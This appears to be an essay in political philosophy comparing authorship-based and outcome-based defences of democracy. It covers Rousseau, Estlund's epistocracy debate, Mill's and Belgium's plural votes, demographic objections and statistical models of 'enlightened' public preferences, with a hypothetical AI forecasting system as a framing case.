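# Democratic Authorship and Better Outcomes as Reasons to Keep Political Decisions Human

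## Two reasons for people to make political decisions

In a democracy, people make the laws they live under, usually through representatives whom they elect and can vote out. Philosophers defend this arrangement in two ways. One defence, based on authorship, is that a law rightly binds people only if they made it, directly or through representatives they control. The other, based on results, is that elected governments tend to do better by their people than kings, juntas or councils of the wise, and that a country should have an elected government as long as this remains true. If some person or machine governed better than the people do, only the first defence would still support democracy.

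Suppose a country needs a new income tax law. After a year of hearings, lobbying and amendments, its parliament passes a compromise by nine votes. A forecasting system drafts a rival bill overnight. For years the system has predicted the effects of tax changes on revenue, jobs and poverty more accurately than the finance ministry or any outside economist. It predicts that its bill would raise as much money as parliament's, eliminate fewer jobs and leave the poorest tenth of the population better off. Nobody disputes this forecast.

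Someone who cares only about results would choose the system's bill, but someone who cares about authorship would ask who made it. If the bill becomes law merely because the system issued it, something other than the taxpayers governs them, however well it does so. On this view, parliament can use the forecast only as good advice. The system's bill does better on every count here, but if it had helped the poorest tenth while causing more job losses, somebody would have had to decide how many jobs the gain was worth, which no forecast can determine. Philosophers call goals such as helping the poor and protecting jobs, and the weights people give them, ends. They call the measures chosen to reach them means.

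In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy, which people confuse in everyday speech. Both are moral concepts, so even a very powerful government can lack them. He uses taxes as an example. Authority is the moral power to create duties by giving commands. If the state orders you to pay a tax and this gives you a duty to pay it, the state has authority over you in that matter. Legitimacy is a moral permission. The state acts legitimately if it may rightly issue the order and jail you for refusing.

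Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes authority from other reasons to comply with the law. A taxpayer may pay because she fears prison or thinks she owes her neighbours the money anyway, but neither motive depends on the state's authority. The state has authority over her only if she ought to pay because the law requires it, and that duty must hold in at least some cases where the law is mistaken.

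Estlund's definition of legitimacy also requires the permission to come from the process that produced the command. Someone who judges governments purely by results would reject that condition, so it is more useful to define legitimacy broadly, as a moral permission to make and enforce binding decisions, whatever its source. Opinion polls measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a government has this permission, and people can believe this even of a tyrant.

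Proceduralism is the view that a decision's authority depends at least partly on how people made it. Instrumentalism is the view that a form of government can be justified only by the quality of its results. The authorship reason is one kind of proceduralist argument. Another is that fairness requires giving everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome.

### Laws of one's own making

The classic source of the authorship reason is *The Social Contract* (1762), by the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Rousseau starts from the claim that nobody has natural authority over anybody else, and asks what could make government legitimate. He wants an association that protects each member with the strength of all, and in which each member still obeys only himself. His solution is for everyone to hand over everything to the whole community. Since each person belongs to that community, he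 gains the same right over the others that he yields to them. The community then directs itself by the general will, which is the will its members share as citizens for the common good, rather than for their private interests. A law is an act of this will, in which the whole people decides for the whole people. Living under such laws is a form of freedom because, as Rousseau puts it, "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty".

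On this account, a people cannot give away its right to make law. Rousseau argues that a people can transfer its power but not its will. It can want what a ruler wants today, but it cannot sensibly promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow, and a people that simply promises to obey gains a master and stops being a people. However, he allows that a ruler's commands can pass for the general will as long as the people are free to oppose them and do not. That freedom requires that those who delegated a power be able, in practice, to take it back, a condition one may call revocability.

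Rousseau held this view even though he doubted that the people were good at legislating. They always want their own good, he writes, but often fail to see it. He thought the best laws would come from "a superior intelligence" that understood every human passion but felt none, and that cared about our happiness though its own did not depend on it. But he says that whoever drafts the laws has no right to enact them. The people could not give that right away even if they wished to, because only their free vote can show that the drafter's will agrees with theirs. So Rousseau could let the forecasting system write the tax bill, provided the people voted on it. He would have trouble with the parliament's bill too, since he also holds that nobody can represent the people's will for them.

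The citizen who votes against the tax and loses is the obvious difficulty. Rousseau replies that majority rule rests on an earlier unanimous agreement, and that a citizen whom the others compel to follow the general will is "forced to be free". Estlund, who defends democracy, does not accept arguments of this kind. He says that majority rule means some people rule others, and that this needs to be justified.

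The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's version of the idea puts less weight on the individual vote. He argues that modern law is legitimate only if the people it addresses can also understand themselves as its authors. This requires rights to speak, organise and vote, and a public debate that feeds into legislation, so that a citizen who opposed a tax and lost the argument can still regard the law as the product of a process that was as much hers as anyone's. The system's tax bill would fail this test if it took effect without such a process, however accurate the system was. It is harder to say whether the bill would pass if parliament approved it without much debate because of the system's track record.

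### Government by whoever does it best

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that it can't be taught. They drug the owner, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They dismiss the one man who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds as a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people and the navigator for the philosopher. Plato thinks that ruling, like steering, is a skill, and that whoever has the skill should rule.

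Plato's comparison of ruling to navigating a ship is much more convincing about how to reach a goal than about which goal to choose. A navigator knows how to reach a port, but that knowledge doesn't tell him which port the owner should want. Plato believed that philosophers also knew which goals to pursue. Someone who doubts this can still accept half of his conclusion and let experts decide how to achieve the goals that the people choose.

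Modern instrumentalists reject rule by philosopher-kings but still judge governments by their results. The American philosopher Richard Arneson, for example, holds that democracy is legitimate only when it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. An instrumentalist therefore supports democracy only as long as the evidence favors it. She may have good evidence now, since rulers who face elections have a motive to avoid disasters and millions of voters know things about their own lives that no ministry does. She also needs a measure for scoring policies, such as income per head or lives saved, and choosing that measure is itself a political decision.

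### The argument for rule by the knowledgeable

Rule by those who know more, or who decide better, goes by the name of epistocracy. The term covers a council of sages and also milder schemes that give such people extra votes. Estlund breaks the argument for it into three premises, which he calls tenets:

1. The Truth Tenet: there are true standards for judging political decisions, and these standards do not depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
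2. The Knowledge Tenet: some people, relatively few, know those standards better than others do.
3. The Authority Tenet: their better knowledge is a warrant for their having political authority over the others.

Democrats who want to escape the conclusion have to deny at least one of these tenets. Habermas, and theorists who treat votes as bare preferences, deny the Truth Tenet. Those who think political wisdom is evenly spread deny the Knowledge Tenet. Rousseau, Estlund and Viehoff deny the Authority Tenet. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) groups these views in much the same way in *Estlund on Epistocracy*. Socrates also denies the Knowledge Tenet, but for an unusual reason. In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund reads him as agreeing that the wise have a special claim to rule, and as escaping the conclusion only because he thought nobody was wise enough.

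Denying either of the first two tenets has implausible consequences. If there are no standards independent of the procedure, a citizen can complain that parliament broke its rules in passing the tax but not that the tax is bad, and people who campaign against unjust laws are confused about what they are doing. Estlund's sense of "true" requires only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. As for knowledge, almost everyone thinks that some people's political judgement is much worse than others', which implies that some people's is better. Accepting this is compatible with the idea that everyone is owed equal respect, since that idea was never based on equal political wisdom.

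Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people never consented to their government. Estlund rejects the inference because he thinks political power needs a justification that no reasonable point of view would reject. This requirement matters most for schemes that give some people extra votes.

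Viehoff thinks the step contains two different claims, that people ought to obey the expert because she is an expert, and that experts ought to fill offices whose authority has some other source. A country might well want an economist as finance minister while holding that citizens must follow her regulations because she holds the office, and that they would have to follow a less able minister's regulations too. The same distinction applies to the tax system. If a parliament passed a statute giving the system power to set tax rates, its decisions would bind because of the statute rather than because they are good.

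Viehoff has his own argument against the claim about obedience. He argues that an expert's authority is worth having only if it makes up for weaknesses in its subjects' judgement, which it can do only if they can reliably tell who the expert is. In a divided society they cannot, or they settle on different experts, so no single expert gains authority over everyone. A forecasting system with a long public record seems to answer part of this objection, because anyone could compare its revenue forecasts with the actual revenue, but nobody could check in the same way whether it is right about how much inequality is too much.

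The forecasting system may also not satisfy Estlund's Knowledge Tenet, which concerns knowledge of the standards themselves, because it may be good only at finding the bill that best meets a standard somebody else has supplied. In a second version of Estlund's argument, the standards are ones that people can generally accept, and the knowers are those who can tell which decisions meet them. A machine could count as a knower in that version without any insight into justice.

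Not every epistocrat relies on the Authority Tenet. The American philosopher Jason Brennan concedes that a nutritionist may not force anyone onto a diet, however healthy it is. In a reply to Estlund quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, Brennan rests the case for epistocracy on what he calls an anti-authority tenet. Roughly, it holds that ignorance and incompetence are grounds for denying people power, even though knowledge does not entitle anyone to it. In the tax case, this shifts the burden to parliament, which has to explain why it may impose the worse bill on people who will have to live with it.

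### Mixed views

Many people who think about democracy, including Estlund, accept both reasons to some degree. If the point of democracy were only to give everyone an equal chance to affect the outcome, the country could toss a coin between the two tax bills. That would be fair, since nobody could change the result. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, concludes that people want votes to count partly because they expect votes to contain some intelligence. The argument works well against pure fairness but is weaker against the authorship reason, whose defenders can reject the coin toss because it expresses nobody's will.

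Estlund combines the two reasons by comparing democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong, so a verdict is binding even when it is mistaken. But it would not be binding if trials picked out the guilty at random. Estlund thinks the same is true of democratic laws, a view he calls epistemic proceduralism. These laws are binding because democratic procedure does better than chance and is the best of the procedures that people can generally accept. A more accurate procedure may exist, but on his view accuracy alone would not give it authority.

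A person who values both democratic authorship and good outcomes can go a long time without finding out which matters more to her. She may say that the tax law is ours and that it is better than what a dictator would have given us. She has to choose only when someone or something else decides better than the people, and then she must say how large an improvement would justify giving up how much authorship. For most of the argument's history, the better decision-maker was a person or a group of people. Viehoff writes of experts as persons throughout, and adds that his argument extends to bodies such as legislatures. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a preprint that surveys the field, considers which of its basic assumptions AI may force theorists to rethink. One candidate is the assumption that a better ruler would be human.

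Ten cases help separate these ideas. John Stuart Mill's proposal of extra votes for the educated, and a similar scheme once used in Belgian elections, test the Authority Tenet because both give some voters more power than others at least partly because of their education. Estimates of how a better-informed public would vote help distinguish a law that matches what people want from a law that people helped to bring about. Governments with independent central banks hand over the choice of means while trying to keep control of the ends. The social cost of carbon, an estimate in money of the damage done by a tonne of emissions, raises the problem of measurement because the estimate depends on judgements about whose losses count. Futarchy, a scheme in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies, separates ends from means as sharply as any proposal has.

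The remaining cases involve AI directly. Redistribution rules that an AI designs and people choose by vote come close to Rousseau's drafter, who has no right to legislate. Software that votes or drafts for citizens raises the question of how much of the work people can hand over and still count as joint authors of the result. The case of Diella, the AI system that Albania's government named a minister, raises the question of who actually holds the power that goes with the title and who can withdraw it. The last two cases are the argument for handing government to an AI that outperforms every legislature and the arguments against doing so. Both assume that the AI gets better results, so the case for keeping decisions human has to rest on authorship alone.

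## Extra votes for the educated: Mill's proposal and Belgium's elections

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that nearly every adult should have a vote and that some should have several. He expected the right to vote to spread until manual labourers made up most of the British electorate. This worried him because labourers had little schooling and because a class with a permanent majority could pass laws in its own interest, which he called class legislation. He refused to exclude labourers from voting, though doing so would have dealt with both worries.

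Mill wrote that people whose work is the same every day learn from political argument that distant events affect them, but that nobody bothers to argue with people who have no vote. They are like spectators at a trial, where the lawyers address only the jury. He also thought rulers tend to overlook people whose votes they don't need. Besides these claims about results, Mill made a claim about justice, which comes closer to the authorship reason. If someone has to pay taxes, obey the law and perhaps fight, the state ought to tell him why, ask for his consent, and count his opinion "at its worth, though not at more than its worth".

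As exceptions to universal suffrage, Mill would have refused the vote to anyone who could not copy out a sentence of English and do a simple sum in front of the registrar. He would also have excluded people who paid no tax, because he thought they would be spending other people's money, and anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years. He hoped to keep these groups small by putting schooling within everyone's reach and charging every adult a small direct tax.

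Mill's case for extra votes starts from two people who share some business and disagree about it, so one of them has to give way. He thought it more unjust for the better judgement to give way to the worse than the reverse, and he regarded national politics as shared business of this kind. He admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought it could be done roughly for large groups. With weighted votes, nobody has to give way completely, because every opinion still counts for something.

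Mill would have preferred the state to examine people's education directly, but Britain had no national system of schooling or examinations that could do this, so he proposed to go by occupation. He ranked employers above labourers, foremen above ordinary hands, skilled workers above unskilled ones, and bankers and merchants above shopkeepers. Anyone who had done one of the higher jobs successfully for about three years could have two or more votes, as could members of the professions, university graduates and people who had passed certain public examinations. He wanted even the poorest person to be able to earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. Mill refused to make wealth the test, because people often get rich by luck and because he thought that tying votes to money would discredit the whole idea. He did say that property owners who already had votes in two constituencies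 should keep them until someone devised a better test of education.

Mill set no maximum number of votes per person, but he held that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else combined, because the educated could then pass class legislation of their own. If 100 of every 1,000 voters qualified for extra votes, eight votes each would give them 800 against the other voters' 900, which is within his limit, but ten each would give them 1,000, enough to govern alone.

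Mill did not regard any of this as a temporary measure. He would have opposed equal voting even if it produced good laws, because he thought a constitution shapes what citizens believe and should not lead them to think that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. He also thought people would accept unequal votes. He wrote that having no vote at all is an insult, but that only a fool minds admitting that somebody else understands a subject better.

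### Belgium's plural votes

Belgium later gave some men extra votes in national elections, for reasons that had little to do with Mill's. Before 1893 only men who paid enough tax could vote, about 2% of the population. In April 1893, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Why did Belgium adopt proportional representation?*, the labour movement called a general strike for universal male suffrage. Liberal and Catholic politicians would not accept one man, one vote, so parliament compromised by giving every man at least one vote and some men more.

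The Belgian Senate's *Le suffrage universel plural pour les hommes* (2019) gives the rules. Every man had one vote from the age of 25 in lower house elections and from 30 in Senate elections. A father aged 35 or over got an extra vote if his home was assessed for at least five francs of personal tax. A man aged 25 or over got an extra vote if he owned property worth at least 2,000 francs or received at least 100 francs a year in interest or similar income. Men with educational qualifications could get two extra votes. Nobody could have more than three votes, and voting became compulsory.

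By the commonly cited count for 1894, about 854,000 men had one vote, 294,000 had two and 223,000 had three. The men with extra votes were 38% of the electorate and cast 60% of the votes, which breaks Mill's rule that people with extra votes must not be able to outvote the rest. In principle, the men with three votes and about two-thirds of those with two, together about 30% of the voters, could have cast a majority of the votes.

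It is hard to tell how much the extra votes changed the results. The electorate grew from 2% to 21% of the population, but the Catholic party, already the largest, won the 1894 election with 53% of the votes and 68% of the seats. The Liberals got 30% of the votes and 13% of the seats, and the Socialists 17% and 18%. Most of the gap between votes and seats came from a rule that gave all of a district's seats to any party with more than half of its votes. Belgium adopted proportional representation in 1899, and in 1900 the Catholics won 57% of the seats with 48% of the votes. These percentages count votes, not voters, so we can't tell from them how the parties would have done if each man had had one vote. The Senate's historians think that the extra votes left the dominance of the middle and upper classes almost intact. Opponents made the same complaint at the time. A document of the Belgian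 Chamber of Representatives argues that plural voting let a minority govern, and quotes a deputy, Bara, on the possibility that most electors would choose one candidate but a minority's extra votes would elect another.

Belgium dropped the system after the First World War. Parliament introduced one man, one vote for the 1919 election and put it in the constitution in 1921, though most women had to wait about three more decades. Discri's *Droit de vote des étrangers* quotes the justification that equal suffering and endurance in the war had given people equal rights to express their political wishes. Mill had thought that a man who might have to fight was owed a vote, and the Belgians extended similar reasoning to equal votes.

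Belgium's experience is weak evidence about whether educated voters decide better. A man could get an extra vote for having a family and a taxable home, or for having savings, and Mill had rejected wealth as a test. The justification for ending the system also had nothing to do with whether the extra votes had improved the laws. Belgium does show how a country might choose who gets extra votes. Its politicians settled the criteria by bargaining, and the conservative side wanted to limit workers' influence.

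### Estlund's reply

Estlund does not deny that education improves people's political judgement, but he thinks that giving the educated extra votes for that reason commits the expert/boss fallacy. He illustrates the fallacy with religion. If one religion were true, and knowing the truth were enough to justify ruling, its followers would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt it. The believers would be the experts, but the people they proposed to rule could not be expected to see that.

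Estlund's acceptability requirement, his condition on justifying political power, counts only objections from what he calls "qualified" points of view. A point of view can be mistaken and still be qualified, so Catholic doctrine cannot justify coercing atheists even if the doctrine is true. If someone rejects equal rights because he thinks his race should rule the others, his point of view is disqualified and his objection does not count. Estlund has no general theory of which points of view are qualified. He admits this in *Reply to Commentators* (Estlund 2009), in response to the philosopher David Enoch, who had called his use of the requirement ad hoc. He also admits that he offers little positive argument for the requirement beyond extending the idea of religious toleration to politics, and that he spends most of his effort answering objections to it.

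Mill set a similar condition. He wanted the people with fewer votes to be able to understand the grounds for extra votes and recognize them as just. So he and Estlund disagree mainly about whether education is such a ground.

Estlund's argument against giving educated people extra votes is known as the demographic objection. Educated people differ from everyone else in more than their education. At some times in the past, he notes, Americans with a college education were overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. A reasonable person could think that giving such people extra votes would do more harm through their shared blind spots than good through their schooling. Estlund does not have to show that this is true, only that someone could believe it from a qualified point of view.

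Mill might respond by giving educated women, educated poor people and educated members of minorities enough extra votes to make up for their small numbers. Estlund replies that the educated might still share some damaging trait that nobody has identified or could correct for. He calls these objections conjectural, but takes them seriously because of the literacy tests that American states once used to stop Black citizens from voting. Even if a literacy test had no measurable effect on the balance of race, class, sex or religion among voters, Estlund thinks it would be reasonable to worry that literacy went along with some other bias. Without this worry, he thinks, we would have no good basis for objecting to the test. He concedes that he can take the argument no further.

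Another philosopher, Yuval Eylon, asked why the same suspicion doesn't count against majority rule, since people who vote together may share biases too. Estlund answers that equal voting singles nobody out. If the state gives graduates extra votes, everyone else can ask "why them and not me?", and the state has to answer that graduates are better judges. Majority rule requires no such comparison, since each voter has the same number of votes, and those who lose may be on the winning side next time.

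This only partly helps Estlund, because his alternative to Mill, epistemic proceduralism, also depends on democracy doing better than chance. He thinks the claim that it does is acceptable to all qualified points of view, and that nobody can show the same of rule by the educated. But he writes that he isn't sure whether a reasonable person might doubt that majorities do better than a random choice of laws. He falls back on the claim that majorities would beat chance if voters cared more about the common good than they now do.

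He accepts the consequence that a country of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would lack the feature on which democratic authority depends. But he thinks surveys of voters' ignorance prove less than people suppose. Parents also do badly in surveys about how to raise children, but may still make good decisions about their own.

Estlund also has to explain how a procedure that does better than chance can create duties for people who never agreed to it. He argues that refusing to agree is sometimes wrong, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't release a person from authority. For example, if some people in a place with no courts set up jury trials much like ours, anyone who refused to accept the juries' verdicts would be acting wrongly and would still be bound by them. Estlund calls this normative consent, and he substitutes it for the actual consent that Rousseau required.

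### Does the requirement rule out too much?

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's reply does not block every epistocratic argument and overlooks some plausible epistocratic views. But he also offers a modest argument against giving experts authority. The options open to a government may depend on who is choosing. For instance, a parliament elected by equal votes might be able to raise taxes without provoking mass evasion, while one elected by weighted votes could not. If so, the second parliament might make the best choice open to it and still do worse than a less competent parliament with better options. The effect of equal votes on people's willingness to cooperate is then one of the results to weigh.

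Mulligan, who is sympathetic to epistocracy, makes a more direct attack in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015). He proposes a "viability constraint". Unless we are anarchists, we assume that some government can be legitimate, so an objection that would rule out every plausible government must be bad. He then constructs a demographic objection to democracy. Democracy's defenders often appeal to a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is slightly more likely than not to choose the better of two options, and they vote independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. Mulligan calculates that a majority vote of just over 2,600 people who are each right 52% of the time does better than a single despot who is right 98% of the time. But a reasonable person could think that shared biases cancel this advantage.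 Mulligan cites Bryan Caplan's finding that the public underrates the benefits of markets and of trade with foreigners, and studies that found that racial prejudice cost Barack Obama votes in 2008. He considers this much better evidence than anyone has produced for the demographic objection to epistocracy.

Mulligan also rejects the idea that equal voting is a default that needs less justification than weighted voting. If coercion is what needs justifying, the natural default is no government. Estlund defines democracy as the collective authorisation of laws by the people subject to them. Mill's scheme would seem to meet that definition, since everyone votes.

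After 1893, a Belgian worker with one vote helped to make his country's laws, as did his employer with three. If the definition of authorship requires only that the people bound by the laws also make them, Belgian men had it. To object to the employer's extra votes, the worker needs a further claim, either that authors should have equal shares or that nobody may claim a larger share on grounds the others can reasonably doubt. Estlund makes such a claim, and Rousseau comes close to one when he argues that each person gains the same right over the others that he yields to them.

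Mulligan is less convincing when he treats the two demographic objections as equivalent. His own objection gives people a reason to doubt that democracy works well, but it doesn't identify anyone whom the state has ranked below anyone else. His point about evidence is stronger. He thinks a reasonable objection must rest on some evidence, even if it is inconclusive, whereas Estlund allows people to reject a regime on the mere suspicion of a bias they can't name. Mulligan adds that the literacy tests in the American South were so hard that almost anyone would have failed them. Officials designed them to exclude Black voters, so we can learn very little from them about how an honest literacy test would work.

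### Knowing more and voting worse

Ingham and Wiens give a stronger version of the objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021). They ask whether anyone has a reason to believe that competent voters vote better, rather than whether a reasonable person could reject that claim. Defenders of epistocracy start from the plausible idea that knowledge makes a person more likely to vote for the better option, and conclude that people who have the knowledge are more likely to vote for it than people who lack it. The conclusion doesn't follow. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take statins can still be at higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people whose risk was already high.

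An example with invented numbers shows how the same thing could happen in an election. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two parties, one of which is better. Half are partisans, who follow politics closely because they enjoy it and like to win arguments, and half are casual voters. Without much knowledge, a casual voter has a 65% chance of choosing the better party, while a partisan has a 35% chance, because partisans tend to seek out news that confirms what they already think. Knowledge raises everyone's chance by ten percentage points. The voters then take a knowledge test, and most of those who pass are partisans, because partisans are more likely to have learned about politics.

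| Voters | Number | Chance of choosing the better party | Expected votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans who pass | 400 | 45% | 180 |
| Casual voters who pass | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Partisans who fail | 100 | 35% | 35 |
| Casual voters who fail | 400 | 65% | 260 |

Voters who pass the test choose the better party 51% of the time, compared with 59% for those who fail, and the average for the whole electorate is 55%. If only those who pass may vote, the average falls to 51%. If they get two votes each and the others keep one, as Mill might have arranged, it falls to just under 54%. The average falls in both cases even though learning more makes every voter better at choosing.

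The result reverses if uninformed partisans have a 55% chance of voting for the better party. Those who pass would then do better than those who fail, by 67% to 63%. In this example the test helps if uninformed partisans are less than about 17 points worse than uninformed casual voters, and it does harm if the gap is larger. To measure the gap, someone would have to know who voted for the better party, and people disagree about which party that is.

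Brennan's competence principle is roughly that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent political decisions. He replies to the demographic objection by arguing that voters don't generally vote selfishly, so an electorate in which the privileged were overrepresented would not simply serve itself. Ingham and Wiens answer that the problem can arise without selfishness or prejudice. Suppose that members of a minority have good historical reasons to distrust one of the parties and are less likely to have gone to university. In an election where that party is worse, the minority will tend to vote for the better party, and an education test will remove some of their votes.

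Choosing voters by lot is one way around this problem. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra has proposed that a random sample of citizens take part in an exercise to build their competence and then vote on everyone's behalf. If everyone selected takes part, the sample resembles the whole population except that it knows more. Ingham and Wiens agree that this avoids their objection. Brennan's version adds an examination at the end, which brings the problem back because those who pass may differ from those who fail in the same ways as before.

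Ingham and Wiens do not object to experts in general. They are happy to let engineers choose between two designs for a bridge. Engineers differ from other people, but most of those differences don't affect which bridge they would choose, and a panel can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. In an election, almost anything about a person may affect the vote. Part of the reason is surely that voters, unlike the engineers, choose ends as well as means. A graduate with an extra vote has to decide, for example, how many jobs a tax cut for the poor is worth. Ingham and Wiens's argument may not apply to an AI ruler at all, since it concerns how to select people from a population.

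Estlund thinks the demographic objection shows that reasonable people could reject rule by the educated, but he does not endorse the objection himself. Ingham and Wiens fully endorse their own objection, but conclude only that nobody has given us a reason to expect the improvement that epistocrats promise. They do not claim that educated voters are worse than others, or that universal suffrage is better than epistocracy.

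Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, argues that this doubt applies equally to proposals for more democracy. If a country has long restricted the vote to people who pass an examination, reformers who promise that universal suffrage will improve decisions face the same problem, since the new voters may have biases of their own. Gibbons notes the awkward implication for the history of women's suffrage, since Mill defended it partly because he thought it would lead to better results. He has the same doubt about proposals to give young people's votes more weight so that governments will plan further ahead. The young have a greater stake in the future but may also be less mature.

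Gibbons is willing to grant the reply that democracy is valuable in itself, but says that bad enough results could outweigh that value. Another reply is that democracies have a long and tolerable record while epistocracies have hardly any. Gibbons answers that we can't be sure a particular reform will work just because democracy in general has a good record. He advises caution about replacing institutions that already function well, whether or not they are democratic.

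This makes the advice depend heavily on where a country starts. In 1893 plural voting was Belgium's democratic reform, replacing a system that let 2% of the population vote. By 1919 it was the established system, and one man, one vote was the reform. If the only question had been which voters would make better decisions, and both systems had functioned tolerably well, Belgians following Gibbons's caution would have kept the 2% system in 1893 and the extra votes in 1919. The people who campaigned for the two reforms had other reasons. The strikers of 1893 wanted a say in laws they already had to obey, and the argument that prevailed after the war was that men who had borne the same burdens should have the same say.

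## Counting the votes people would cast if informed

Mill and the Belgian parliament both had to choose which citizens would get extra votes. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), Jason Brennan describes a system, government by simulated oracle, that seems to avoid that choice. Every citizen may vote, on policies as well as candidates. Voters also take a test of basic political knowledge, with questions such as which party controls Congress, and report their income, race, sex and similar details. A statistician then estimates what a public with the same demographics would support if it were better informed. Political scientists call these estimates the public's enlightened preferences. The government would act on these estimates instead of the preferences voters expressed.

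In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people vote on a new tax. Half are rich and half are poor, and 60% of the rich but only 20% of the poor do well enough on the test to count as informed.

| Voters | Number | Support for the tax | Votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed rich | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Uninformed rich | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Informed poor | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Uninformed poor | 400 | 70% | 280 |

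In a plain vote the tax passes with 510 votes, or 51%. If only informed people vote, it gets 150 votes out of 400, or 37.5%. But 300 of those 400 voters are rich, which is the imbalance that the demographic objection is about. The simulated oracle counts both classes at their true size of 500. The statistician assumes that rich people would support the tax at the informed rich voters' rate of 30%, and poor people at the informed poor voters' rate of 60%. The tax then gets 150 plus 300 votes, or 45%, and fails. Support is 13.5 points lower in the informed-only vote than in the plain vote. Six of those points come from knowledge and 7.5 from the shortage of poor voters.

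In this example, the country would get the same result by giving each informed poor voter five votes, each informed rich voter one and two-thirds, and everybody else none. Brennan lists the scheme as a kind of weighted voting in a post titled *Return of the Philosopher King?* on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij develops the idea further in *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (2022) and says Brennan is wrong to call it epistocracy, because nobody loses the vote.

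### How far knowledge seems to move opinion

The method comes from research on opinion polls. The American political scientist Scott Althaus noticed that even when pollsters choose a fair sample of the public, the people who answer their questions are not a fair sample. In his dissertation, *Who speaks for the people?* (1996), he found that well-informed people give opinions more often than the ill-informed, tend to be richer, older and whiter, and are more often male. Well-informed people are also better at choosing the answers that fit their general outlook.

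Althaus used American election surveys that asked people about policy and tested their knowledge. Bryan Caplan, who describes the method on Econlib (2008), compares the test to an IQ test for politics, with questions such as how many senators each state has. Althaus fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates how likely a person is to give a certain answer from their test score and personal details such as education, income, age, race, party, religion, union membership and region. He then raised everyone's score to the maximum, kept their other details the same, and added up the new probabilities.

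According to Ahlstrom-Vij's summary, simulating an informed public changed support for a policy by 6.5 percentage points on average. Individual respondents' probabilities of support changed by 12.8 points on average, but some of these changes cancelled out. On nearly half of the questions about how the country should be governed, the simulated public preferred a different option from the real one. It was less conservative about the environment and equal rights, and more conservative about morality and the proper limits of government, so the changes did not consistently favour one party.

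In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), another American political scientist, Martin Gilens, studied how knowing particular facts affects people's views. The facts included whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. According to Cato Unbound, an online magazine, 41% of Americans in one survey thought foreign aid was one of the two largest items in the budget. Gilens compared people who knew such facts with people who didn't, and also gave the facts to randomly chosen respondents in experiments. He found that many Americans held views they would not have held if they had known the facts. General knowledge tests did not capture this effect, which was largest among the people who scored highest on them.

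Caplan compared the public with economists using the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which, according to the Mercatus Center, 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 economists were asked the same questions. The two groups gave very different answers. In *What Makes People Think Like Economists?*, Caplan found that education brings other people's beliefs closer to economists' far more than income does. He used this finding to answer the suspicion that economists merely think like rich people. Other scholars doubted the size of the gap or defended the public's views on trade. Caplan replied that economists and the public are much further apart than the American far left and far right.

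These differences in opinion do not always change who wins an election. Ahlstrom-Vij cites the political scientist Larry Bartels, who simulated six American presidential elections with fully informed voters. Bartels found that Democrats did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with informed voters, but the same candidate would have won each time. In countries with more parties, voters who change their minds have more alternatives to choose from. Similar studies found that informed voters would probably have changed the result in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

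Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, using a 2017 survey that included six knowledge questions. Of those surveyed, 49.4% said they had voted to remain. He estimated that 54.5% would have done so if fully informed, which would have reversed the result in this group. He treats the example as a demonstration of the method, and it also shows how much the estimate depends on the modeler's choices.

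### Knowledge or something else?

After allowing for the personal details in the survey, the statistician attributes the remaining difference between informed and uninformed people to knowledge. But people choose whether to follow politics, and those who do may differ in ways the survey does not cover. Ingham and Wiens illustrate the same mistake with statins, which doctors give to people already at high risk.

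In the tax example, suppose that some people distrust the state by temperament, which makes them 25 points less likely to support the tax than others of the same class. Suppose also that they like arguing about politics, so they make up 60% of informed people in each class but only 20% of uninformed people. If 45% of the other rich people and 75% of the other poor people support the tax, every figure in the table stays the same, even though knowledge now has no effect on anyone's opinion. If a government taught everyone everything on the test and held a new vote, the tax would still get 51%. The simulated oracle would report 45% and reject a tax that a majority of fully informed voters would support.

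Ahlstrom-Vij has some evidence on how much this matters. When he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes to his referendum model, simulated support for remaining in the European Union fell from 54.5% to 51.9%, halving the estimated effect of knowledge. When he left out party and union membership, support rose to 55.7%. He notes that Remain leads in all three models, and suggests averaging several reasonable models when people disagree about which one to use. However, he had complete answers from only 1,467 people, and sampling error alone could explain Remain's 3.8-point lead in the model that includes authoritarian attitudes.

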